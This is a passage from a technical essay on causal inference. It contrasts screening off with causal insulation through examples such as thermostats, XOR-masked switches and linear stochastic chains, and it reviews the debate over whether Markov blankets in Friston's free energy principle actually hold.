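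The encrypted message and the smoke alarm get the same results on all four tests, although the alarm lets nothing in and the channel lets everything in. The tests cannot distinguish them because each test either observes B or sets it. The fifth row distinguishes them by leaving the boundary to work as usual. Causal insulation only rules out influence that goes around the boundary, so any amount can still pass through it.

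The harder the key is to guess, the less well the channel screens off the receiver from the sender. If the key is 1 only 10 per cent of the time, an eavesdropper who reads B can guess the message with 90 per cent accuracy, and the conditional mutual information falls to 0.47 bits. If the key is always 0, the message crosses in plain text and the conditional mutual information is zero. In general, it equals the eavesdropper's uncertainty about the key.

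Counting the key as part of the boundary restores screening off here too, since B and U together determine I. But the enlarged boundary screens off only for an observer who knows both B and U, and who can therefore read the message.

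## Influence without dependence: the thermostat and the masked bit

Screening off can also hold where causal insulation fails. This happens when something counteracts every outside influence, as when a heater with a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. An observer who finds no correlation between the indoor and outdoor temperatures may then wrongly conclude that thick walls keep the room's temperature steady.

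### A heater that cancels the weather

Take a thin-walled room with a heater that responds to the weather. O is the number of degrees by which the weather would push the room above or below its usual temperature if the heater did nothing about it. B is the number of degrees by which the heater raises or lowers the room, compared with its usual output. I is the room's actual deviation from its usual temperature:

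- B = −O;
- I = O + B + N.

O and N are normally distributed with mean 0. O has variance 1, and N, which is independent noise from cooking and visitors, has variance 0.1. The weather affects the room directly through the walls and indirectly through the heater.

The two effects cancel, which leaves I = N. The room's temperature is independent of the weather, both unconditionally and given the heater's output, so B screens off I from O. But if someone jams the heater at a fixed output b, then I = O + b + N. The room now warms or cools one degree for every degree of change outside, so causal insulation fails. Of the four tests, the room passes the two that involve observing B and fails the two that involve setting it, which is the reverse of the smoke alarm's results.

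Screening off holds trivially here, as it did with the window sensor that never erred, because the weather can be inferred exactly from the heater's output. The room and the weather are also independent when we don't condition on the heater's output, but this is not trivial, because it depends on the heater cancelling the weather's effect on the room.

### Total and direct effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives names to the two answers. The *total effect* of O on I is what happens to I when someone sets O and everything else responds as usual. The *controlled direct effect* is what happens when someone changes O from o* to o while holding the variables in between at a chosen value b:

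E[I | do(b), do(o)] − E[I | do(b), do(o*)].

The total effect on the room is zero because the heater's response, −(o − o*), cancels the controlled direct effect, o − o*. The insulation formula holds B fixed, so it tests for a direct effect and leaves out the heater's response.

Pearl also defines a *natural* direct effect, which holds the variables in between at the values they would have had under o*. In a linear system such as this room, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal. They can differ when a treatment works only in combination with aspirin and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect is then zero, because it keeps his aspirin at the untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is nonzero if someone gives him aspirin whether or not he is treated. The guard bit from the first section has the same structure, since the outside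 has an effect there only when someone fixes the guard.

### A slightly inaccurate heater

Real heaters make errors. Let B = −O + M, where M is an independent error with variance 0.1. Now I = M + N, which still doesn't depend on the weather. But it does once we know the heater's output. If the heater is running hard, the likely reason is cold weather. If we then learn that the day is mild, the extra heat must be an error, and the room is probably too warm. The conditional covariance is

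Cov(I, O | B) = Cov(I, O) − Cov(I, B) × Cov(O, B) / Var(B) = 0 − 0.1 × (−1) / 1.1 = 0.091,

and the conditional mutual information is 0.47 bits. The table gives the mean of I, first without and then with the information that O = 1. Wherever someone observes or sets B, its value is −1.

| Treatment of O and B | Exact heater | Inaccurate heater |
|---|---|---|
| Observe O, observe B (screening off) | 0 → 0 | −0.09 → 0 |
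| Observe O, set B | −1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| Set O, observe B | 0 → 0 | −0.09 → 0 |
| Set O, set B (causal insulation) | −1 → 0 | −1 → 0 |
| Set O, ignore B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The first section showed that screening off implies insulation if every combination of b and o occurs and the condition for Rule 2 holds. The heater's errors make every combination possible. Insulation fails here, so screening off must fail too. The errors act as small accidental experiments. Among days with the same heater output, the room is on average one degree warmer for each extra degree of weather, which equals the direct effect. A more accurate heater provides less of this evidence. If the error variance falls to 0.001, the conditional mutual information falls to 0.007 bits.

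The weather, heater and room show the same pattern of independence as the two flats and their smoke alarm. A causal search algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore output O → B ← I, which wrongly implies that the weather does not affect the room.

The usual textbook example is Germund Hesslow's, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) sets out in linear equations. A birth-control pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises that risk. If the two effects happen to cancel, pill and thrombosis are independent, and a false graph in which both cause pregnancy fits the independences perfectly, so no one can detect the mistake from data on these three variables alone.

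### How likely is a cancellation?

Suppose the heater responds without error, so that B = −cO. Then I = (1 − c)O + N, and room and weather are independent only if c is exactly 1. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines based the standard defence of faithfulness on this kind of observation in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. The parameter values that make influences cancel have Lebesgue measure zero. Here they are a single point on the line of possible values of c, and in a model with several parameters they form a surface without volume. A smooth distribution over the parameters therefore gives them probability zero. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, cite this as a well-known result for any fixed causal graph.

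But the theorem is about volume, and it bears on probability only if the parameters, natural or engineered, come from a smooth distribution. Holly Andersen objects that biological systems that maintain an equilibrium have parameters concentrated around the balanced values. People also aim for balance. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, retells Daniel Steel's example of city planners who improve the roads, expect more speeding, and hire just enough police officers to keep traffic deaths where they were. The heater's manufacturer would aim for c = 1 for a similar reason.

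A value of c close to 1 is also nearly as bad as c = 1 exactly. With c = 0.98, the correlation between weather and room is 0.06, and it would take about 1,000 independent days of readings for it to stand two standard errors above zero. This is why *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* treats plain faithfulness as insufficient for estimation from finite samples. The statistician needs dependences large enough to detect, and the values of c close to 1, unlike the single value c = 1, form an interval of nonzero length.

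### Kennaway's control systems

Under both replies, someone or natural selection still has to tune the heater. The heater responds to a reading of the weather, so it has to be tuned to how much the weather changes the room's temperature. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, regards the idea that control systems work this way as a common misconception, since the heater would not oppose any disturbance it failed to sense. A thermostat senses the room's temperature instead, and this feedback makes the tuning unnecessary.

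Kennaway's simplest controller works as follows, in the letters used here:

- dB/dt = k(R − I);
- I = O + B.

R is the target temperature and k determines how fast the heater reacts. The heater's output rises while the room is below target and falls while the room is above it. The output stops changing only when I = R. If the weather suddenly shifts by one degree and stays there, the room is off by one degree at first and by e^(−kt) degrees after time t. The lasting effect is zero for the whole range of positive k, so the measure-zero argument does not apply. Weather and heater still offset each other, but the feedback loop brings the heater to the right output.

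Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds in steps of a thousandth of a second, with R = 0 and k = 100. The disturbance varied smoothly at random over about a second, a hundred times slower than the controller's reaction time. The room varied 23.2 times less than the disturbance did. These were the correlations:

| Pair | Direct influence between them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heater and room | in both directions | 0.002 |
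| Weather and room | from weather to room | 0.043 |
| Weather and heater | none, only by way of the room | −0.999 |

The correlation was close to zero wherever there was a direct influence and nearly perfect where there was none. Kennaway estimates that correlations below about 0.05 are statistically indistinguishable from zero in runs of this kind.

Calculus explains the first figure. With R = 0, the room's temperature is proportional to the rate of change of the heater's output. The correlation between a quantity x and its rate of change is zero over any period in which x ends where it began, because the integral of x × dx/dt is the change in x²/2. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, where voltage causes a current proportional to the voltage's rate of change. The correlation is zero even though a capacitor has only one mechanism, so nothing is being cancelled. Sampling the voltage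 and current at intervals longer than the voltage's fluctuations also removes all other statistical dependence between the readings.

The second figure is probably not due to chance, although it falls below Kennaway's threshold. Since O = I − B, and heater and room are uncorrelated, the correlation between weather and room must equal the room's standard deviation divided by the weather's, here 1/23.2, or 0.043. This correlation remains because control is imperfect. A faster controller makes it smaller but never zero, so for this pair the violation of faithfulness is robust but approximate.

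The pattern held under several changes to the setup. When the target also varied at random, the heater's output had a correlation of about 0.7 with both the target and the room temperature, and about −0.7 with the weather. It had no correlation with the gap between target and room temperature, which is the only thing the heater responds to. Adding a delay between heater and room made little difference as long as the loop stayed stable. Even when the disturbance changed ten times faster than the controller could react, the heater's output and the room temperature stayed uncorrelated.

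But the heater in these simulations does not screen off the room. I = O + B has no noise term, so someone who knows the heater's output can calculate the weather exactly from the room's temperature. This is no longer possible when part of the disturbance is unmeasured, as it always is in practice. Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part with 90 per cent of the variance and an unmeasured part with the rest. His figures imply that, given the heater's output, the correlation between the room's temperature and the measured weather drops from 1 to about 0.14, because the room's temperature varies much less than even the unmeasured part of the disturbance.

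A search algorithm would do badly with such data. If it had enough data to detect the 0.043, the only remaining independence would be between the heater and the room, and the graph that fits would be B → O ← I, in which the heater and the room cause the weather.

One response is to give hard interventions, which fix a variable at a value, precedence over independence tests. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) argue for this in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* and show that such interventions can identify a causal structure under a weaker kind of faithfulness that allows influences to cancel. In the thin-walled room, jamming the heater is enough to reveal the weather's direct effect.

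Experimenting on a controlled variable itself is harder. Kennaway points out that to set the room's temperature, an experimenter must either overpower the heater, which puts the system in a state it would not normally be in, or add one more disturbance for the heater to remove. He recommends the control theorist William Powers's *Test for the Controlled Variable*, in which the experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to affect some variable. If the variable barely moves, which is evidence of a regulator, the experimenter looks for something else that changed to oppose the disturbance.

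### Does regulation insulate?

A living body keeps its core temperature steady largely by regulation. Whether that makes it insulated depends on whether the regulator is counted as part of the boundary B, part of the inside I, or neither. In the case of sweating, if B is the skin together with the activity of its sweat glands, then holding B fixed on a hot day lets the body overheat, and insulation fails. If the glands belong to neither B nor I and are free to respond, the air temperature barely affects the core, and insulation holds to a good approximation. If their activity counts as part of I, insulation fails again, because a hot day makes the body sweat. Regulation protects one variable, the core temperature, while the rest of the body works harder. It shifts the influence of the weather from the core to the glands, just as it shifted that influence from Kennaway's room to his heater.

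Weinberger's position favours the total effect. He models the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. When it speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the steam valve, and the engine slows down. A brief change in the engine's load alters its speed at once, and each moment's speed affects the next, but the change eventually leaves no trace. Weinberger classes this as a failure of transitivity rather than a cancellation, and holds that the brief change in load is not a cause of the engine's long-run speed. On that view, a room with a thermostat is insulated from passing weather at time scales longer than the heater needs to respond.

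Pearl's discussion of the pill suggests a reason to care about the direct effect instead. The pill's direct effect on thrombosis is a stable biological fact, whereas its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant. Likewise, the weather's direct effect on the thin-walled room is the same all year, but its total effect rises from zero to one when the heater runs out of fuel.

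The total effect seems the better of the two measures of whether a regulated inside is insulated, because the other measure disables the heater and so describes a different system. But the total effect is zero only if the disturbance is small and slow enough for the regulator to handle and, for some regulators, temporary. A lasting change in load, for example, alters the speed of an engine with a Watt governor. A claim of insulation by regulation has to include these conditions.

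The outside influence also has to reach the sensor in the same way as everything else. A candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat responds to its own temperature and turns the heating down. The regulator then carries the candle's influence to places the candle alone would hardly have affected. Cells are also regulated and noisy, which matters for the dispute over the free energy principle.

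### The masked bit

Jamming the heater exposed the weather's influence. In the next example no such experiment exposes anything. Two switches control a lamp inside a locked house, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. One switch (O) is outside the front door. The other (K) is in the cellar, and every night a caretaker leaves it up or down on the toss of a fair coin. Somebody outside sets O each morning, and a meter records once a day whether the lamp is on. Writing 1 for "up" and "on",

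I = O XOR K.

The boundary B is a shut hatch that has no connection with any of this. The lamp is on with probability 0.5 whatever position the outer switch O is observed in or set to, and whether the hatch is observed, set or ignored. The house therefore passes all five tests. Yet on every day, if the outer switch had been in the opposite position, the lamp would have been in the opposite state.

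The influence here is at the level of the single unit. Pearl also defines the controlled direct effect for a single unit, which in this case is one day with background u. For the lamp, the effect is I(o = 1, u) − I(o = 0, u). It is +1 on days when the cellar switch is down and −1 on days when it is up, so its average is zero. A medicine that cured half its patients and made the other half worse could look equally inert in a trial, which matters if harm to a patient means being worse off than he would have been without the medicine.

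The influence of O on I shows once K is known. When the cellar switch is down, for example, the lamp is on if the outer switch is up and off if it is down, so O provides a full bit of information about I. Including K in the boundary therefore breaks both screening off and insulation. In the example of the two radios, by contrast, including the broadcast in the boundary repaired screening off. The key masked the transmitted bit in the encrypted message in the same way that K masks the influence here.

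The mask works only if the coin is fair. If the caretaker left the cellar switch up on 60 per cent of nights, the lamp would be on 60 per cent of the time with the outer switch down and 40 per cent with it up. So a perfectly masked bit is also a measure-zero case, and it probably occurs mainly where somebody built it, as in cryptography.

*When Dependence Disappears* argues that nature produces approximate cases of influence without dependence, and does so without fine tuning. In its example, the effect of predators on the growth of their prey changes sign between two phases of an ecological cycle, and if the system spends equal time in each, the pooled data show almost no connection. But an equal split is itself a kind of fine tuning. If the phases took up 60 and 40 per cent of the time and had equally strong effects, a fifth of the effect would remain in the pooled data. The argument is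 more convincing about weak dependence in small samples, which is the paper's final claim, than about independence.

### What would have happened on the same day

Statements such as "the lamp would have been off" are counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe the three levels as seeing, doing and imagining. A counterfactual is about a day that has already happened, so the coin toss stays the same, whereas a new experiment would have a new toss. To evaluate a counterfactual, we infer the background u from what happened, change O in the model, and recalculate I with the same u.

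Suppose that today the outer switch was down and the lamp was on. Then the cellar switch must have been up, and if the outer switch had been up too, the lamp would have been off. We have to know the wiring to work this out. If the lamp had been connected to the cellar switch alone, so that I = K, the same observation would still show that the cellar switch was up, but the lamp would have been on whether the outer switch was up or down.

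Emadi (2026) proves in *The Causal Description Gap* that no number of hard interventions can distinguish these two wirings, even if each one reveals its resulting distribution exactly. In a building with m such lamps, each with its own outer switch and hidden coin, knowing the exact result of every such intervention would still leave m yes-or-no questions open, one per lamp. Whatever weaker form of faithfulness Mazaheri and colleagues assume must therefore exclude the masked bit.

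Ibeling and Icard use almost the same example, with the lamp on when the switches match. They calculate that the probability that the lamp would be on with O up and off with O down is 1/2, whereas multiplying the two separate probabilities would give 1/4. They also prove that experiments determine such counterfactual probabilities only in a topologically negligible set of models, and that no statistical test can verify an assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactuals from experiments. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as opening the wall and looking at the wires.

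Someone can also detect the influence by experiment if the background stays fixed. The cellar switch doesn't move until night, so a person who flipped the outer switch twice in an afternoon while watching the lamp would see it change each time. The experiment works because it tries both settings on the same unit. Pearl notes that this is rarely possible with people, since a patient who has had the treatment is no longer an untreated patient. It is impossible when the mask changes with every use, as the key does in a properly encrypted message.

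## A cell in steady state: the dispute over the free energy principle

A cell's surroundings affect its interior only through the membrane, so the membrane insulates the interior. Karl Friston's free energy principle also requires the membrane to screen off the interior from the surroundings, which does not follow from insulation.

### What the principle says

The principle concerns systems in a *steady state*. Such a system keeps changing, but the probability of finding it in any particular state stays the same. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, state that any "thing" that reaches a steady state away from thermodynamic equilibrium behaves as if it were performing a simple kind of Bayesian inference. They define a thing by its Markov blanket, so B has to screen off I from O. They also require that the inside does not directly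 influence the blanket's sensory states, and that the outside does not directly influence its active states.

The inference is supposed to work as follows. The inside encodes a belief q about the outside, in the form of a probability distribution. *Variational free energy* combines the improbability of the system's own state with the inaccuracy of this belief. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, write the original version, in the letters used here, as

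F(b, i) = −log p(b, i) + D(q ‖ p(o | b, i)).

D is zero if q matches the correct distribution over the outside and positive otherwise. If B screens off the inside from the outside, p(o | b, i) equals p(o | b), so the correct distribution depends only on the state of the blanket. Friston claims that the inside and the active states move, on average, in directions that lower F. A cell would then look as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings and acting to keep itself in probable states.

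Physical laws, however, are stated in terms of forces, not conditional independence. Defenders of the principle therefore look for blankets that arise from *sparse coupling*, where the inside and the outside exert no direct force on each other. Every directed path between them then passes through B, so sparse coupling gives causal insulation in both directions.

The literature often moves from causal insulation to screening off without an argument. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) infers that internal and external states are conditionally independent because they can influence each other only through active and sensory states. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) defines a blanket by conditional independence and illustrates it with a cell membrane that mediates all interactions between the inside and outside of the cell.

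### The primordial soup

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston set out to show that blankets form spontaneously. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles moving through a viscous fluid. Newtonian and electrochemical forces act between the particles at short range, and a third of the particles exert no electrochemical force on the others. Bruineberg and colleagues describe how he found a blanket in the result:

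1. He stopped the simulation and assumed that the soup had reached its steady state.
2. He drew up a matrix with a 1 wherever one particle electrochemically affected another, and a 0 everywhere else.
3. He took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside.
4. He read the matrix as the arrows of a Bayesian network and collected the parents, children and co-parents of the inside. These particles formed the blanket, and the rest were the outside.

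On a map of the soup, the blanket surrounds the inside like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the particles are densely packed and the forces are short-range, so a cluster interacts mostly with neighbouring particles.

The matrix records forces, so at best the procedure finds the particles through which influence has to pass. Checking whether those particles screen off the inside would require many snapshots and an estimate of the conditional probabilities. Even the insulation is doubtful, because the matrix leaves out the Newtonian forces, and a particle outside could push one inside without the matrix recording it. Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this omission. The 2013 procedure also applied the usual rules for finding parents, children and co-parents directly to dynamical couplings, and Friston and colleagues later conceded in a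 footnote that the rules do not directly apply to them.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues also object on philosophical grounds that Friston mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. They use the term *Pearl blanket* for a Markov blanket in the original sense, which is a set of nodes in a model. A *Friston blanket*, a name they credit to Martin Biehl, is a physical boundary between an organism and its environment.

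They show how easily authors slide from one to the other. Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", and on the next page that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The philosopher Jakob Hohwy goes further and uses the blanket to define internalism, the view that perception and thought take place entirely inside the mind's boundary.

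Pearl blankets alone don't settle where an organism ends, as in the example of the doctor's hammer. If authors add metaphysical premises about real boundaries, the support for their conclusions comes mostly from those premises rather than from the mathematics.

The objection is convincing for the soup, because the soup's graph depended on a choice about which forces to count. It is weaker against a blanket defined by a steady state. Once we have chosen the variables, the frequency of each combination of inside, membrane and surroundings is a fact about the cell, and it determines whether the membrane screens off the inside from the surroundings. The forces are also facts about the cell. Whether sparse forces produce this independence is a mathematical question, and a system with three variables is enough to answer it.

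### Three variables in a chain

Let the outside drive the boundary and the boundary drive the inside:

- dO = −O dt + dW₁;
- dB = (O − B) dt + dW₂;
- dI = (B − I) dt + dW₃.

In a short time dt, O moves a fraction dt of the way to zero, B moves the same fraction of the way to O, and I moves the same fraction of the way to B. Each variable also receives an independent random kick, dW, with variance dt.

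B insulates I from O. If someone holds B at a constant value b, I settles into fluctuating around b with variance 1/2, whatever O does.

To see whether B also screens off, we need the covariances in the steady state, where they no longer change. For example, the kicks add 1 to the variance of O per unit of time and the pull towards zero removes 2 Var(O), so Var(O) = 1/2. The full set of balance equations is:

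- 0 = 1 − 2 Var(O);
- 0 = Var(O) − 2 Cov(O, B);
- 0 = 1 + 2 Cov(O, B) − 2 Var(B);
- 0 = Cov(O, B) − 2 Cov(O, I);
- 0 = Cov(O, I) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(B, I);
- 0 = 1 + 2 Cov(B, I) − 2 Var(I).

Solving them in order gives Cov(O, B) = 1/4, Var(B) = 3/4, Cov(O, I) = 1/8, Cov(B, I) = 7/16 and Var(I) = 15/16. The covariance of O and I given B is then

1/8 − (1/4 × 7/16) / (3/4) = −1/48,

and the corresponding correlation is −0.039. B does not screen off I from O, although O can reach I only through B.

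The covariance between O and I given B is negative, even though a higher O eventually raises I, because I depends on the history of B, which the present value of B does not determine. I is a weighted sum of past values of B, plus noise, and the value from a time τ ago has weight e^(−τ). Suppose B is 0 now and O is high. Since O changes gradually, it was probably high earlier too and pulled B up, which suggests higher past values of B. But a high O also means that B has probably been rising, and if it has only reached 0, it used to be lower. In this chain the second effect is slightly stronger. Given the present B, the covariance between the present O and the value of B a time τ ago is −τe^(−τ)/12, which is negative for every positive τ. Multiplying by the weight e^(−τ) and integrating over τ gives −1/48.

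A correlation of −0.039 is small. It equals 0.001 bits of conditional mutual information, and about 2,600 independent snapshots would be needed to put it two standard errors from zero. It is small partly because all three variables change at the same speed. If instead each cell's surroundings never changed, and O varied from cell to cell with variance 1, the correlation given B would be +0.34. The inside would then have averaged the boundary's noisy readings of the same O, so it would hold information about the surroundings that the latest reading lacks.

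The correlation vanishes if O returns to zero half as fast as in the original chain and its noise has variance 0.75 per unit of time. The two effects then cancel, and B screens off exactly. A small change in the rate or the variance brings the correlation back.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) make a general objection of this kind in *Causal blankets* and credit it to Nathaniel Virgo. If the present boundary screens off the inside from the outside, the inside cannot hold more information about the present outside than about the present boundary. That excludes ordinary memory, such as a squirrel's memory of where it buried a nut. The squirrel keeps this information while it is asleep in its nest, when nothing in its senses or movements reveals where the nut is.

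### Neither condition implies the other

Biehl and colleagues found that Friston's 2013 paper defined a blanket as a pattern of missing forces, whereas his later papers defined it as conditional independence in the steady state. They used linear systems with Gaussian noise to prove that neither definition implies the other. The chain is one such system, and it has sparse coupling without screening off.

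For the converse, take an inside and an outside that act on each other directly, with a boundary that has no connection with either:

- dO = (−O/2 − I) dt + dW₁;
- dI = (O − I/2) dt + dW₃.

O pushes I up and I pushes O down, much as prey feed predators and predators reduce prey. The pair tends to circle around the origin, and a high O is as likely to occur with a high I as with a low one. In the steady state the two are independent with variance 1, so the boundary screens them off from each other. But as with the thermostat, there is a direct influence despite the independence. If somebody holds O at 1, I settles around 2.

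Biehl and colleagues also showed that a system can meet both conditions without justifying the claim that it performs inference. In the 2013 version, the belief q can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Newer versions avoid the counterexamples by assigning the belief to the most likely state of the inside given b. But that state is a function of b, so it isn't clear why the inside, rather than the blanket, should be said to hold the belief.

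Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. They accept that in general neither condition implies the other, and they restrict the principle to systems that meet both. They attribute the misunderstanding to the early papers, which considered only simple cases and did not state the restriction.

The reply is logically sound, but it makes the principle less informative about cells. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) still presents the principle as an explanation of why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment. If a thing is defined as having a blanket, we can't apply this explanation to a particular cell until someone has checked that its membrane screens off the inside from the outside.

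### The circulating part of the flow

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when sparse coupling produces a blanket. They divide the motion of a system in steady state into two parts. One part carries the system towards more probable states and balances the spreading effect of the noise. The other, the *solenoidal* flow, circulates among equally probable states, like coffee going round in a stirred cup, and leaves the probabilities as they are. For linear systems the relation is

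J = (Q − Γ)H.

J holds the forces, with one entry for the effect of each variable on each other variable, so sparse coupling puts zeros in J. Γ holds the strength of the noise, and Q holds the circulation between each pair of variables. H is the inverse of the covariance matrix. An entry of H is zero exactly when two variables are independent given all the others, so screening off puts zeros in H.

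If nothing circulates, Q is zero and J = −ΓH. With independent noise, the zeros of J and H are then in the same places, and sparse coupling guarantees a blanket. A chain in which neighbours pull on each other equally is an example:

- dO = (B/2 − O) dt + dW₁;
- dB = ((O + I)/2 − B) dt + dW₂;
- dI = (B/2 − I) dt + dW₃.

Here Cov(O, I) is 1/4, and B accounts for all of it. Given b, the average outside and the average inside are both b/2. Da Costa and colleagues call a mapping from the average inside to the average outside a synchronisation map, and it is their basis for saying that the inside represents the outside.

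For each of the four systems, the table gives the mean of I, first without and then with the information that O = 1. B is 0 wherever it is observed or set. Observing means taking a snapshot, and setting means holding a variable constant until the system has settled.

| Treatment of O and B | One-way chain | One-way chain, unchanging outside | Reciprocal chain | Circling pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
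| Observe O, observe B (screening off) | 0 → −0.05 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Observe O, set B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Set O, observe B | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| Set O, set B (causal insulation) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |
| Set O, ignore B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.33 | 0 → 2 |

Like the smoke alarm and the encrypted message, the one-way chain passes the two tests where we set B and fails the two where we only observe it. Holding B constant for a long time makes its history constant too, but observing B at a single moment does not determine its earlier values.

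When there is circulation, Heins and Da Costa's condition comes from multiplying out the equation for J. If the inside exerts no force on the outside, B screens off exactly when the products Q_Ok × H_kI sum to zero over every variable k other than O. In the one-way chain, the term for B is 24/109 and the term for I is −20/109. They nearly cancel, leaving 4/109, so the dependence is weak but not zero.

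Friston and colleagues propose a standard form that guarantees a blanket. It allows no circulation between internal or active states and external or sensory states. It also makes internal states independent of sensory states, and active states independent of external states, given all the other states. The one-way chain does not have this form, because its circulation between B and I is −5/16. The standard form therefore excludes the simplest model of perception, in which a sensor drives the internal states without being affected by them.

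Biehl and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with a stricter form, which also excludes circulation between the inside and the active states and between the outside and the sensory states. Sensory states then cannot act on the inside directly, so Biehl and colleagues doubted that these states should still be called "sensory". Friston and colleagues answer that the stricter form may be very common where forces have a short range. Their example is a bacterium whose surface (the sensory states) covers a layer of protein filaments (the active states).

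Circulation does not always destroy a blanket. Suppose the outside drives a sensor, the sensor drives the inside, the inside drives an actuator, and the actuator drives the outside. If each variable moves towards half the value of the one before it, all at the same speed and with equal noise, the sensor and actuator screen off the inside from the outside exactly. Friston and colleagues mention circular arrangements like this as an exception to their standard form. But this blanket depends on the symmetry of the loop. If the actuator stops affecting the outside, for example, the sensor and actuator no longer screen off the inside from the outside.

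### How common are blankets?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) examine linear systems with weak coupling and conclude that the statistical structure the principle requires arises only in a very narrow class of them. They show that the arrangement of forces Friston had claimed would generally produce blankets can create dependences between variables that exert no force on each other. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) extend the conclusion to living things. They argue that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, while the feedback in organisms spreads dependence so widely that blankets should be highly unusual.

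The measure-zero argument from the previous section supports them. For a fixed pattern of missing forces, screening off holds only if the strengths of the remaining forces satisfy an equation, just as c had to equal 1 for the heater to cancel the weather. Here the argument counts against exact blankets, unless something pushes the strengths towards values that satisfy the equation.

Heins and Da Costa agree that sparse coupling does not generally produce blankets, but reply that whether blankets are rare depends on which systems one expects to find in nature. If each part of a large system interacts with only a few others, they argue, both Q and H will consist mostly of zeros. The condition for a blanket is a sum of products of their entries, and in a large enough system almost every product will contain a zero. For nonlinear systems they also require locality, meaning that the circulation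 between two variables depends on those two variables alone.

This argument assumes too much. Local forces put zeros in J, but Q need not have zeros in the same places. In the one-way chain, every force acts between neighbours, yet the circulation between O and I is −1/8. The assumption about H is even closer to the conclusion, because a zero in H is already a conditional independence. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether these assumptions are fair depends on what real systems are like, and they leave checking realistic models to future work.

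The weaker claim that thick boundaries approximately screen off the inside from the outside is more plausible. Adding a second boundary variable in series to the one-way chain shrinks the correlation between outside and inside, conditional on the whole boundary, from −0.039 to −0.013. But if the outside never changes, the second variable only reduces the correlation from 0.34 to 0.28. An approximate blanket therefore requires both short-range forces and surroundings that change about as fast as the boundary responds, so a bacterium in a stable pond may not have one.

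### Conditioning on the history

If the problem is that the present boundary lacks its history, the obvious fix is to include that history, as Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) propose in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that there is rarely a reason to expect the inside and the outside to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often a reason to expect them to be dependent. Under mild assumptions, however, the two are independent given the whole history of those states.

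The repair works in the one-way chain. Once we know every past value of B, the only remaining uncertainty about I comes from its own random kicks, which are independent of O. Even adding just one reading of B, from one time unit earlier, shrinks the covariance of O and I from −0.021 to −0.006.

The reciprocal chain shows why some assumptions are necessary. The present state of its boundary screens off the inside from the outside exactly, but the boundary's full history does not. That history is a common effect of the two sides, like the smoke alarm. O and I both push B, so B's movements roughly indicate the sum of O and I. If O is high, I was probably low, and the correlation between them given the full history is −0.053. The problem disappears if all the random kicks are independent and the boundary consists of sensors that the inside does not move directly and actuators that the outside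 does not move directly.

With that division, screening off over histories agrees with insulation much better than screening off at a single moment does. It also makes the boundary the membrane's history rather than the membrane at one moment, and that history exists only in records or in the traces the membrane has left on either side. To test a cell for such a blanket, a biologist has to film the membrane for as long as the cell's memory lasts.

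### Are causal blankets causal?

Rosas and colleagues instead use histories to derive the boundary from data, starting with a world that someone has already divided into an agent and its environment. Two histories of the environment count as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions about the agent's next state, whatever the agent's own history. The sensory state records which group of equivalent histories has occurred. The active state does the same for the agent's histories, grouped by the predictions they lead to about the environment. Together, the two states form the *causal blanket*.

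A causal blanket does not require a steady state, and it allows the system to have memories that are not visible in the boundary's present state. Rosas and colleagues prove that a causal blanket exists for every division of a system into two parts and is essentially unique. The drawback is that there is one even between the two halves of a stone, so finding a causal blanket does not show that the division is natural.

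They therefore measure how well the blanket works by checking whether the next states of the agent and the environment still depend on each other, given both full histories. If the next states are independent, the blanket screens off the two histories from each other. Any dependence that the blanket does not capture may come from measuring too rarely, so that influence has time to cross the blanket between measurements, or from the two parts behaving as a single whole.

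These blankets are causal in the sense defined by the economist Clive Granger, in which one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the second series beyond what the second's own past allows. This kind of causation is association with an order in time. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that the construction guarantees conclusions about counterfactuals only if the data include the whole system.

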